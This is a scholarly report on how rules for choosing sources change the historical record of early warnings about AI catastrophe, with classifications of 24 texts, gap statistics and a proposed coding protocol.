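A partial answer is that the rule covers only influence that somebody can demonstrate. A text fails it when there is no record of later writers on AI catastrophe having read it, which doesn't prove that none did. A missing reference is stronger evidence against influence in some kinds of text than in others. Bainbridge gave references throughout her paper but none to Norbert Wiener, so it is fairly likely that his article played no part in it. The lack of named sources in Jones's novel is almost no evidence about what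 influenced him. If the rule allowed undocumented influence, historians could link any two similar texts and would be back to comparing contents.

A more troubling objection is that the rule favours texts that influential later writers happened to cite. Canguilhem compared a precursor to a runner who is ahead of his contemporaries but behind the person the historian takes to have won the race. Good's 1965 paper owes much of its standing to Vinge, who quoted it in the essay that later writers read. The 1970 paper has the better argument about danger, and the 1959 report stated the idea first, but Vinge quoted neither. A well-known source also keeps being cited, because somebody who needs an early source for the intelligence explosion will cite the one that everybody else cites.

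Later writers can take up a text long after its author has died, which can change whether it counts under this rule. Wiener's 1960 article gained much of its present standing among writers on AI catastrophe from 2013 onward. A historian applying the rule in 2010 could have left the article out, but one applying it today would have to include it.

This is a serious fault if the aim is to find out what people in 1960 were worried about. It matters much less if the aim is to explain where later writers got their ideas, since they did get them from the works they happened to read. A historian can reduce the problem by dating each later use of a text as well as the text itself. The entry for Wiener would then list an article from 1960, Weizenbaum as a reader in 1976, and a revival of interest in the 2010s.

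## How the record changes under each rule

Applied to the same 24 texts, the five rules select groups that differ in size, starting date and continuity. The classification below is original to this report and based on the preceding sections. "Yes" means that a text passes on both readings, "borderline" that it passes only on the lenient one, and "no" that it fails both.

| Text | Agency | Superiority | Intelligence | Harm | Transmission |
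|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler 1863 | borderline | borderline | borderline | borderline | borderline |
| Forster 1909 | no | borderline | no | yes | no |
| Čapek 1920 | yes | borderline | no | yes | no |
| Williamson 1947 | yes | borderline | no | borderline | no |
| Turing 1951 | borderline | yes | yes | borderline | borderline |
| Wiener 1960 | borderline | borderline | borderline | yes | yes |
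| Good 1965 | borderline | yes | yes | borderline | yes |
| Jones 1966 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Good 1970 | yes | yes | borderline | yes | borderline |
| Lukasiewicz 1974 | borderline | yes | borderline | borderline | no |
| Weizenbaum 1976 | no | borderline | no | borderline | no |
| Fredkin 1979 | yes | yes | yes | borderline | no |
| Bainbridge 1983 | no | borderline | no | no | no |
| Perrow 1984 | no | borderline | no | borderline | borderline |
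| Parnas 1985 | no | borderline | no | borderline | borderline |
| Borning 1987 | no | borderline | no | yes | no |
| Moravec 1988 | yes | yes | yes | yes | borderline |
| Leveson and Turner 1993 | no | no | no | no | borderline |
| Vinge 1993 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Joy 2000 | borderline | yes | borderline | yes | yes |
| Yudkowsky 2001 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bostrom 2002 | yes | yes | borderline | yes | yes |
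| Bostrom 2003 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Posner 2004 | yes | yes | borderline | yes | no |

Only three texts get a yes in every column, and the earliest is Vinge's 1993 essay. Butler's letter is borderline in every column, so under any rule, whether the record starts in 1863 depends on how one reads the letter.

### Close decisions

Butler's letter is a borderline case on intelligence because its wording is ambiguous. In the text reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler admires the "intelligent play" of a watch's parts and imagines future machines with minds in perpetual calm. But when he describes how people will become the inferior race, he names power and self-control, not intellect. He also writes that self-acting power will be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race", which could mean that machines will be intelligent or that they will have something else that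 serves the same function.

Two years later, in an article for the same newspaper, Butler argued against his own letter. He called it a mistake to treat machines as living creatures and "anticipate their final triumph over mankind". He described machines instead as extra limbs of the human body, so a man with an umbrella and a pocket-book was a more complex organism than a man without them. The article doesn't change the letter's classification, but it would probably have failed every content rule if the test set had included it instead of the letter.

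Wiener's article is borderline on agency. His checkers-playing machines learn their own tactics, so they choose their means, but only within a game. There is very little choice in his other examples. The bottle factory keeps making bottles, and in his retelling of the sorcerer's apprentice, an enchanted broom keeps carrying water until the boy almost drowns. Wiener never describes a machine that finds another route when somebody blocks the first, and he worries that people won't know in time that they should intervene.

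Parnas's eight essays fail the intelligence rule on both readings. One of them is about AI, and a distinct passage is normally enough for the lenient reading, but the danger he describes comes from inconsistent rules of thumb that make a program unpredictable. A more intelligent program might have less of this problem.

Although later writers often quote it, Good's 1965 paper is a borderline case on harm. Good estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that "the sign is uncertain". He thought the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make humanity redundant. "Redundant" could mean extinct or just unnecessary, so the paper fails the strict reading, which requires death or collapse.

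The 1959 report doesn't have this ambiguity. Good (1959) wrote of extermination and of the need to give machines the right aim. He also expected a sudden change, because he thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was close to a critical size. The report would probably pass all four content rules on the strict reading. If the test set had included it instead of the 1965 paper, the strict record under all four rules would start seven years earlier.

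The transmission column required decisions about passing mentions and uncertain links. Critch and Russell's paragraph on early warnings counts as history rather than as part of an argument about dangerous machines, because otherwise a passing mention would be enough for Butler's letter and Čapek's play to qualify. Parnas and Perrow are borderline because Borning used their work, but whether Borning was writing about AI catastrophe is disputed. The Therac-25 report is borderline because a 2025 study of AI loss of control applies accident-analysis methods that Leveson developed after the report.

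Wiener's article passes easily, because Weizenbaum quoted it in 1976, and Dafoe and Russell wrote in 2016 that Wiener had clearly stated a problem that "we still have not solved". The 2013 post that drew attention to it, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, would be weaker evidence by itself, since its writer remarked on how closely the article resembled ideas already being discussed on LessWrong.

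### Sizes and gaps

On the strict reading, the agency rule admits 11 texts, from these years:

1920, 1947, 1966, 1970, 1979, 1988, 1993, 2001, 2002, 2003, 2004

The differences between them are:

27, 19, 4, 9, 9, 5, 8, 1, 1, 1

The longest gap is therefore the 27 years from Čapek to Williamson. The lenient reading adds Butler 1863, Turing 1951, Wiener 1960, Good 1965, Lukasiewicz 1974 and Joy 2000. Butler adds a 57-year gap, from 1863 to 1920, while the other five shorten later gaps.

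The same calculation for the other rules gives these results:

| Rule | Strict: size | Strict: longest gap | Lenient: size | Lenient: longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 11 | 27 years (1920–1947) | 17 | 57 years (1863–1920) |
| Superiority | 13 | 14 years (1951–1965) | 23 | 46 years (1863–1909) |
| Intelligence | 8 | 14 years (1951–1965) | 15 | 88 years (1863–1951) |
| Harm | 13 | 40 years (1920–1960) | 22 | 46 years (1863–1909) |
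| Transmission | 7 | 28 years (1965–1993) | 14 | 88 years (1863–1951) |
| All four content rules | 5 | 22 years (1966–1988) | 15 | 88 years (1863–1951) |
| Agency, superiority and harm | 8 | 18 years (1970–1988) | 17 | 57 years (1863–1920) |

Under every rule, the lenient reading admits more texts but gives a longer gap, because of Butler's newspaper letter. Without the letter, the longest gap under the lenient reading would be 27 years for agency, superiority and harm, 14 for transmission, and nine rather than 88 for intelligence.

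On the lenient reading, every text that passes the intelligence rule also passes the other three content rules, so requiring all four excludes no more texts. Adding superiority and harm to the agency rule also leaves the same 17 texts. On the strict reading, the combinations exclude some texts. Turing's talk, Good's 1965 paper and Fredkin's interview all pass the intelligence rule but fail when all four are required, mostly because they say too little about what the machines would do to people.

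On the lenient reading, the superiority rule excludes only the Therac-25 report. The report fails because the operators could keep up with the machine. In fact, one of the machine's faults appeared only when an operator worked too fast for it. A rule that admits 23 of 24 texts chosen to be difficult comes close to the conceptual stretching that Sartori objected to.

### Which texts open and close the gaps

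Four texts in the set are older than Turing's 1951 talk. On the strict reading, Forster and Čapek pass the harm rule, Čapek and Williamson pass the agency rule, and none of the four passes any other rule. A historian who applies the intelligence rule strictly will therefore report that the record starts in 1951. On the lenient reading, Butler passes that rule but the three works of fiction after him still fail, so the historian will report an 88-year gap between Butler and Turing.

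On the lenient reading, the superiority and harm rules give the fullest record of this period, because both admit all four texts. Forster's "The Machine Stops" has the most effect on the record's early continuity, since it divides the 57 years between Butler and Čapek into gaps of 46 and 11 years. Including or excluding Williamson's story has less effect.

The set has five texts from the 1980s, by Bainbridge, Perrow, Parnas, Borning and Moravec. The agency and intelligence rules admit only Moravec's *Mind Children*, whichever reading the historian chooses. On the lenient reading, the superiority rule admits all five and the harm rule admits all but Bainbridge's paper. A historian interested in machines that go wrong will therefore find more precursors in the decade than one interested in machines with minds.

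The strict harm rule admits fewer texts from the decade, only Borning and Moravec, and leaves a 17-year gap from 1970 to 1987. Borning (1987) notes that portions of a preliminary version appeared in October 1984 in the report of a physicians' congress on preventing nuclear war. If that version counted, the gap would shrink to 14 years.

The transmission rule leaves the fewest texts. On the strict reading, Good's 1965 paper is the only text that passes between Wiener's 1960 article and Vinge's 1993 essay. Good's paper also connects Vinge to the 1960s, since Vinge quotes it and the next oldest text in the set that he is known to have cited is Moravec's 1988 book.

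The line stops at Good. His paper has 112 numbered references, 29 of them to his own publications. For the intelligence explosion he cites only his own 1951 book review, 1959 IBM report and 1962 essay. Butler, Turing and Wiener are not in the list. Good mentions a remark that the mathematician Max Newman made to him in 1946 about using a computer as "rough paper". Newman was also a regular panellist on the radio programme where Turing gave his talk, so Good could have heard about the talk from him, but nothing in the paper suggests that he did.

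Most of the other documented links in the set, such as Borning's use of Parnas, lie outside this line. The links make the record look like several short conversations, even where the dates are close together.

### Removing fiction, non-academic writing and Good

A result that depends on one kind of text, or on one author, is fragile. The next table repeats the strict counts after removing some of the texts. Each cell gives the size and then the longest gap in years.

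| Rule | Full test set | Without fiction | Scholarly articles only | Without Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 11; 27 | 8; 9 | 4; 23 | 10; 27 |
| Superiority | 13; 14 | 12; 14 | 6; 19 | 11; 15 |
| Intelligence | 8; 14 | 7; 14 | 3; 28 | 7; 15 |
| Harm | 13; 40 | 10; 17 | 6; 17 | 12; 40 |
| Transmission | 7; 28 | 7; 28 | 5; 28 | 6; 33 |
| All four content rules | 5; 22 | 4; 8 | 2; 10 | 5; 22 |

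Excluding fiction removes the works by Forster, Čapek, Williamson and Jones. Under the agency rule, the record loses three texts and its longest gap falls from 27 years to nine, but only because it now starts in 1970 instead of 1920. Under the harm rule, the record starts in 1960 instead of 1909. The record under the transmission rule doesn't change, because none of the four works met that rule.

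On the lenient reading, with fiction excluded, the longest gap is the same under all five rules: the 88 years from Butler to Turing. The test set contains only fiction from that period. Butler's letter may also count as fiction, because Critch and Russell describe him as a fiction writer. If it is excluded too, the record starts no earlier than 1951 under any rule.

The result for the 1960s depends partly on which text represents 1966. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a non-fiction book from that year in which Cade argued that nations would have to surrender control to "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by nations that had. The test set uses Jones's novel instead. If it had used Cade's book, removing fiction would have left one more text from the decade.

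**Scholarly venues.** Eleven of the 24 texts appeared in journals, professional periodicals, conference proceedings or scholarly collections: those by Wiener, Good (both papers), Lukasiewicz, Bainbridge, Parnas, Borning, Leveson and Turner, Vinge, and Bostrom (both papers). This test excludes every text from before 1960. It excludes Turing's talk because he gave it on the radio, although academics such as Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi were regular members of the panel that discussed each week's presentation. It would also exclude Good's 1959 report because it was a company research report.

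Counting only scholarly articles shrinks the record most under the intelligence rule, leaving Good's 1965 paper, Vinge's essay and Bostrom's 2003 paper. All the scholarly articles in the set between Lukasiewicz in 1974 and Vinge in 1993 are about unreliable automation, so a historian who also requires machine intelligence excludes that period almost by definition. Admitting university-press books would add Moravec and Posner and shorten the agency rule's longest gap from 23 years to 18.

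Removing both of Good's papers changes the record little under the content rules. Jones's novel came out a year after the 1965 paper, so the gap that ended with that paper grows only from 14 years to 15. Under the transmission rule, the gap grows from 28 years to 33, and Vinge no longer has a link to the 1960s.

However, Good, a statistician, and Jones, a novelist, are the only 1960s entries that meet the intelligence rule on the strict reading. Removing both leaves no entries between Turing in 1951 and Fredkin in 1979, a gap of 28 years.

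**Before and after 1993.** Seventeen of the texts date from 1863 to 1988 and seven from 1993 to 2004. On the lenient reading, each rule admits six of the seven later texts. The four content rules admit the same six, and the transmission rule differs only in admitting the Therac-25 report instead of Posner's book. On the strict reading, the number of later texts admitted ranges from three under the intelligence rule to six under the superiority and harm rules.

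The results vary much more from rule to rule for the earlier group. On the lenient reading, the rules admit between eight of the 17 texts (transmission) and all 17 (superiority), and on the strict reading, between two (transmission) and seven (superiority and harm). This supports the impression that disputes about the length of the record are mostly about the years before Vinge. But the test set exaggerates the contrast between the periods, because it has only one study of unreliable automation from 1993 onward. Including more of the later engineering literature would probably have made the results vary for that period too.

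### Whether the reading matters as much as the rule

For the size of the record, the choice of reading matters more than the choice of rule. Switching from the strict to the lenient reading adds 6 texts under the agency rule, 10 under superiority, 7 under intelligence, 9 under harm and 7 under transmission:

(6 + 10 + 7 + 9 + 7) ÷ 5 = 7.8

Switching rules changes the count by an average of 3.4 texts on the strict reading and 5 on the lenient one. Two historians who agree on the agency rule but differ on borderline cases could report 11 texts and 17. Two who read strictly but disagree about whether agency or harm is essential would report 11 and 13, and might think they almost agreed.

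Equal counts can be misleading because they may contain different texts. The strict superiority and harm rules each admit 13 texts but share only nine. Of the two, only the superiority rule admits Turing's talk, Good's 1965 paper, Lukasiewicz's article and Fredkin's interview, which are all about machines with superior minds. Only the harm rule admits Forster's story, Čapek's play, Wiener's article and Borning's paper. The first group would suggest that the early worry was about intelligence, and the second that it was about dependence, revolt and war.

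The average of 7.8 also reflects how the set was built. The set deliberately favours hard cases, and 39 of the 120 cells in the classification are borderline. A set of mostly clear cases would have shown a smaller difference between readings. Another reader might also have marked fewer cells as borderline. Nobody has classified the texts independently to check, but TERRA's assessors often disagreed about borderline publications.

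Some individual decisions matter less than they seem to. Williamson's humanoids are borderline on superiority because the story shows that people can't stop them but doesn't clearly make them better at nearly every intellectual task. Counting them as superior would start the strict superiority record in 1947 instead of 1951, but the longest gap would still be 14 years.

### What the set leaves out

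A small, hand-picked set can show how the record changes from one rule to another, but not how many early texts there were. Even the comparison between rules could change with a different selection.

The early gaps are the most sensitive to added texts. *AI Risk & Opportunity* points readers to "The Last Evolution", a 1932 story by Campbell that isn't in the set. If it passed the agency rule, it would split the 27 years between Čapek and Williamson into 12 and 15, and the longest strict gap would become the 19 years from Williamson to Jones. The 19th century has other candidates. Taylor traces the comparison between evolving organisms and evolving technology to a remark by Asa Gray in 1860, three years before Butler's letter, though Gray was probably not thinking of machines that reproduce. Adding one of the later authors Taylor discusses could shorten the gap before Forster.

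The set includes five texts from safety engineering, but the literature on computers and accidental war was much larger. Carter (1984), writing in *Scientific American*, discussed the disaster that could follow if warning sensors mistakenly reported a Soviet attack. He thought that even with very good equipment, some uncertainty would remain about how command systems would perform in a nuclear war. Schaefer, in *'Launch On Warning'*, told readers of a magazine for politically active scientists that recent computer errors had come dangerously close to setting off a nuclear war, a stronger claim than Borning was willing to make. One issue of the RISKS Forum (1985), from late August, lists a discussion of missile-defence software that included Parnas and John McCarthy, a paper on computer unreliability and nuclear war, and an item headed "Can a Computer Declare War?"

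Many of these would pass the harm rule, but few would pass the agency or intelligence rules. Adding ten articles like Carter's to the test set would raise the strict harm count from 13 to 23 and leave the strict intelligence count at 8. The current figures therefore probably understate how much the results of the harm and intelligence rules differ for the 1980s.

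## Which rule suits which historical purpose

People who disagree about whether Butler or Borning belongs in the record often want to use the record for different purposes. A historian tracing an idea to its origin and an engineer looking for past failures would each be right to reject the other's list. Much of the disagreement over rules goes away once each says what their list is for.

### Six purposes

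A historian who wants to know who first stated an idea needs a narrow content rule written for that idea alone. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, says that Good "might have been the first" to set out the essentials of an intelligence explosion, and quotes the 1965 paper. If the rule asks only for a machine that designs a better machine and sets off an explosion, Good's 1959 report already qualifies. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical overview of speculation about AI, goes back further and says that von Neumann considered runaway AI in the mid-1940s and rejected it. Von Neumann comes first if considering the idea is enough, but Good does if the rule requires somebody to assert it. A broad rule doesn't help here because it tends to credit the oldest text about dangerous machines with everything that came later. It would credit Butler with the idea of an intelligence explosion,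 although people build all the machines in his letter.

The transmission rule suits histories of how a field formed. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) starts AI safety with philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, then credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning their concerns into a technical agenda of five problems. This is a sensible starting point for a history of a research community, but not for a history of when people began to worry. A content rule is a poor fit for explaining how the field formed because it can include people who had no influence on it. For example, one of the five problems is scalable oversight, which means supervising a system whose work people can't check in full. Bainbridge described something very similar in 1983, so under a content rule she would count as a founder of the field whether or not anyone in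 it had read her.

Measuring neglect takes the most work. The historian has to fix the rule before searching, look for every text that might meet it, and divide the number that do by a total, such as all AI writing of the period. The choice of total can change the conclusion. Suppose AI researchers published 1,000 papers in some decade, of which 50 discussed the field's long-term future, and ten of those 50 warned of catastrophe. The warnings are 1% of all AI writing, which makes the field look careless, but 20% of the writing about its long-term future, which makes it look fairly worried. The real totals probably differed at least as much, since Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts, found that the vast majority of early publications in the field did not discuss how soon human-level AI might arrive.

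Muehlhauser's study also shows why the search has to be thorough. Of the 65 published forecasts he examined, five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from one person's interviews in 2011 and 2012, so three sources supplied about 70% of the total. He suspected the collection was biased, because contractors working with MIRI had assembled it and MIRI had created the website that published most of the interviews. He thought people from other circles, such as machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts. Lists of precursors are open to the same bias. A transmission rule would make it worse by excluding warnings that everybody forgot, so the neglect would look greater than it was.

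The harm rule suits an engineer who wants lessons for safety practice, if it also covers small accidents whose cause could do much more damage elsewhere. The Therac-25 injured too few people to pass the harm rule, but designers of a power grid or a missile-warning system could repeat its designers' mistake of trusting software too much. The intelligence rule would leave this engineer with Good and Vinge, who vividly describe a danger but report no incidents.

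To test whether people reached the worry independently, a historian needs a content rule and evidence that they did not get it from one another. The sociologist Robert Merton studied cases in which several people make the same discovery separately, and found that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered that such cases occur. For Merton (1963), the point was that the rediscovery kept happening, not "to ask who said it first". A priority rule discards these repetitions, while a content rule alone counts too many, because it includes people who borrowed the idea. For example, the Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie asked colleagues in 1972 about the risk of a machine takeover, but he is weak evidence that others reached Good's fear independently. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reports that Good and Michie had been close friends at Bletchley Park, and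 that Michie chose Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine as reading for a conference that year. Posner is much better evidence, because MIRI, which had every reason to notice a borrowing, judged that he had worked independently.

A history of public fear needs fiction, the press and some evidence that people read them, such as sales, reprints or letters to the editor. Accuracy matters much less. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, whose powers would be "incalculable" a few months after it reached genius level. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser lists other reasons to distrust the article, whose author called Alan Turing "Ronald". The article is therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers believed, but it does show what a mass-circulation magazine told its readers. A historian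 whose rule admits only scholarly writing would exclude it and might conclude that the public had heard nothing alarming about AI.

### "AI pioneers ignored the risk"

The best-known version of this claim is in *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom writes that the pioneers expected human-level AI soon but mostly did not consider anything beyond it. He adds that they "gave no lip service" to any safety concern, let alone serious thought, and finds this astonishing even by the standards of the time. Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, uses the same generation for the opposite purpose, citing Turing as a pioneer who did warn people and contrasting him with the many researchers today who play the danger down.

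Powell's archival research greatly complicates the claim. In June 1972 ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. They included John McCarthy, who had helped name the field. An unpublished outline of the meeting lists "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", city control networks that disregard human values, aids for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. Michie, who organized the meeting, also asked participants in a questionnaire whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate takeover.

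Michie later published survey results from 67 British and American computer scientists. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered the question on takeover called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". That is remarkable for a profession that supposedly never considered the matter, but the published paper contains little about method. AI Impacts (2015) could not tell from it whether Michie had run the poll himself, although his use of the same questionnaire at Lake Como suggests that he did. Respondents may also never have thought about takeover before a colleague asked them about it.

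The Serbelloni group listed the risks but did not pursue them. McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate", and the participants signed a conclusion that asked for more time and committed nobody to further work. Powell calls the excuse disingenuous, since they had speculated freely throughout the meeting. She thinks McCarthy was waiting for AI to help people choose better policies, and that Michie was protecting his funding. A report submitted to the British government that year criticized Michie's research and recommended spending the money on more practical work. Michie had at first planned to discuss only threats, but the group's terms of reference came to include benefits, and a later report by Cordell Green, one of the participants, gave the two roughly equal weight. Michie tried to arrange another conference for 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants.

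How far off respondents thought the danger was may also have played a part. Muehlhauser reports that in the 1972 poll, 27% of respondents expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50 years. Someone who thought the danger was real but half a century away could have ticked "substantial" and carried on with their work as before.

The claim covers at least four different statements, and only some of them hold:

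| What "ignored" means | Purpose and rule | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| None of them raised the danger | priority; intelligence rule | No. Turing and Good raised it in the 1950s. |
| They wrote about it very little | neglect; intelligence rule with a denominator | Plausibly, but nobody has counted. |
| Their warnings did not create a research field | field formation; transmission rule | Mostly, with Good as the main exception. |
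| They saw the danger and did nothing | a record of conduct, which none of the five rules supplies | Largely true of the Serbelloni group, less so of Michie. |

The answer also depends on who counts as a pioneer. Turing, Good and Wiener all stood somewhat apart from the American researchers who founded AI, so Bostrom could leave them out and keep most of his claim. But Minsky was one of the founders, and Muehlhauser quotes him as saying in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Samuel argued in print that the danger didn't exist, so it is hard to say he ignored it. Bostrom's statement that the pioneers mostly did not contemplate superhuman machines may well still be right, since "mostly" allows for these exceptions. His remark that they gave no lip service to safety concerns is too strong, because what the Serbelloni group produced can fairly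 be called lip service.

Earlier histories made the pioneers look more dismissive than they were. Margaret Boden, a historian of AI, wrote that McCarthy refused to join the Lake Como meeting because he thought it too soon to speculate, but Powell found that he attended as an expert speaker. Powell argues that historians have cast Weizenbaum as a lone dissenter in a complacent profession, and so had little reason to look for doubts among the people he criticized.

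### Histories written by critics

Some recent histories recount the history of concern about AI to criticize it. Grba connects speculation about AI with science fiction, religious longing and the interests of the technology industry. He traces the idea of runaway AI from von Neumann and Good to Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge, who he says turned it into an "eschatological vision", one about the end of the world. He remarks that replacing "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" would not change the meaning of many such stories.

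In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) goes back to Jewish and Christian prophecy. Thelot finds six stages in most religious accounts of the end times: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot matches AI to each stage, with job losses as the trials, misaligned superintelligence as the threat, and the researcher who solves alignment as the rescuer. Thelot concludes from the resemblance that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

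Transmission is the right rule for showing that today's worry came from religion or fiction, but neither Grba nor Thelot does enough to satisfy it. Grba comes closer by naming novelists, including Asimov and Clarke, who inspired generations of scientists, although this shows the source of the scientists' enthusiasm more than of their fears. Thelot relies almost entirely on similarity of structure, and the structure fits too many cases. Thelot's own example of a last-minute rescue is scientists working out how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, so a warning can fit most of this pattern and still be sound.

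The religious ancestry that both critics find also depends partly on their choice of texts. They concentrate on people who wrote about superhuman intelligence, several of whom did expect a kind of paradise. Bostrom avoids the word "singularity", partly because of its "almost millenarian" aura. If the critics had used the harm rule, they would have had to consider Borning, who describes a nuclear war that starts with bad message formats and nervous officers and has no utopia after it. A history built from his paper and others like it would make the worry seem to have grown out of engineering. Even a documented religious origin would not show that the danger is imaginary, though it could help explain why some dangers attract much more attention than others. Thelot's question about who would benefit from the promised utopia doesn't depend on that origin either.

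Ben Landau-Taylor has a different purpose in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), which is to find when the general public first believed that technology was about to destroy civilization. He dates this belief to just after the First World War. He finds no such belief in the Industrial Revolution, or in the decades from the 1860s when trains and electric light entered daily life. The nearest case is the "coal question", the worry that industry would end when the coal ran out, which he says intellectuals knew well and the public hardly noticed.

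Butler's letter dates from 1863, but it doesn't contradict Landau-Taylor's essay, which is about popular fear. One pseudonymous letter in a Christchurch newspaper doesn't show that anybody was afraid. When Butler expanded the idea in *Erewhon*, reviewers took it for mockery of Darwin, which if anything supports the essay. Landau-Taylor also acknowledges that philosophers and futurists speculated about artificial minds replacing humanity before the electronic computer existed, a group that could include Butler.

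His claim needs more evidence than he gives. For the years between the wars he quotes a book on mining, a novel and a parliamentary debate, but for the 19th century he reports an absence without describing a search. Anyone could test the claim by searching a large newspaper archive for readers alarmed by machinery, using the vocabulary of the time. Finding more essays like Butler's would not be enough, because he already concedes that intellectuals had such ideas.

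### What stays in dispute

People who agree on a purpose may still disagree about how much weight to give borderline texts. For example, two engineers who both want lessons for safety practice may disagree about Parnas, who discusses a missile defence system that would leave the country worse off only if a government trusted it. Counting such a text as half would hide the disagreement, so it is better to report both the strict and lenient totals and name the texts that account for the difference.

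People will also keep disagreeing about whether one term should cover both the fear of superior minds and the fear of unreliable automation. The Serbelloni outline is the best evidence for a single term, because AI researchers in 1972 put incomprehensible systems and the loss of human decision-making on one list. Powell notes that they shared the worry about incomprehensible programs with Weizenbaum, whom many of them later attacked. But writers on the two fears mostly cited different people, and a machine that resists correction needs different remedies from one that breaks. Two terms seem better for most purposes, such as "machine takeover" and "automation failure", with a note wherever a text belongs to both. Someone studying safety practice can still combine them, as long as no one later treats the combined total as a count of people who feared superintelligence.

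### A protocol

A compiler could avoid most of these problems by doing five things in order:

1. State the purpose in one sentence, including the period and, for a claim about "pioneers" or "the public", who belongs to that group.
2. Fix the rule before collecting texts. If the purpose is to measure neglect, choose the denominator at the same time.
3. Define borderline cases, with an example of a text that only just passes and one that only just fails.
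4. Have two people classify every text separately, and publish how often they agreed before they discussed it.
5. Publish the exclusions, with a reason for each.

Raw agreement can flatter the two coders, so they should also report how far it exceeds chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, does this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each pass 20 of 24 texts and agree on 20, their agreement is 83%. Two people who each passed 20 texts at random would agree on about 72%, because (20/24)² + (4/24)² ≈ 0.72. Kappa is then (0.83 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 0.4, a much weaker result than 83% agreement suggests.

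Compilers rarely publish a list of the texts they excluded, although making one takes little extra work once they have done the reading. The list lets somebody with a different purpose reuse the search instead of starting again. It also shows which omissions were deliberate. If Muehlhauser had published one with his 2012 timeline, readers would know whether he had rejected Wiener's article or hadn't come across it.
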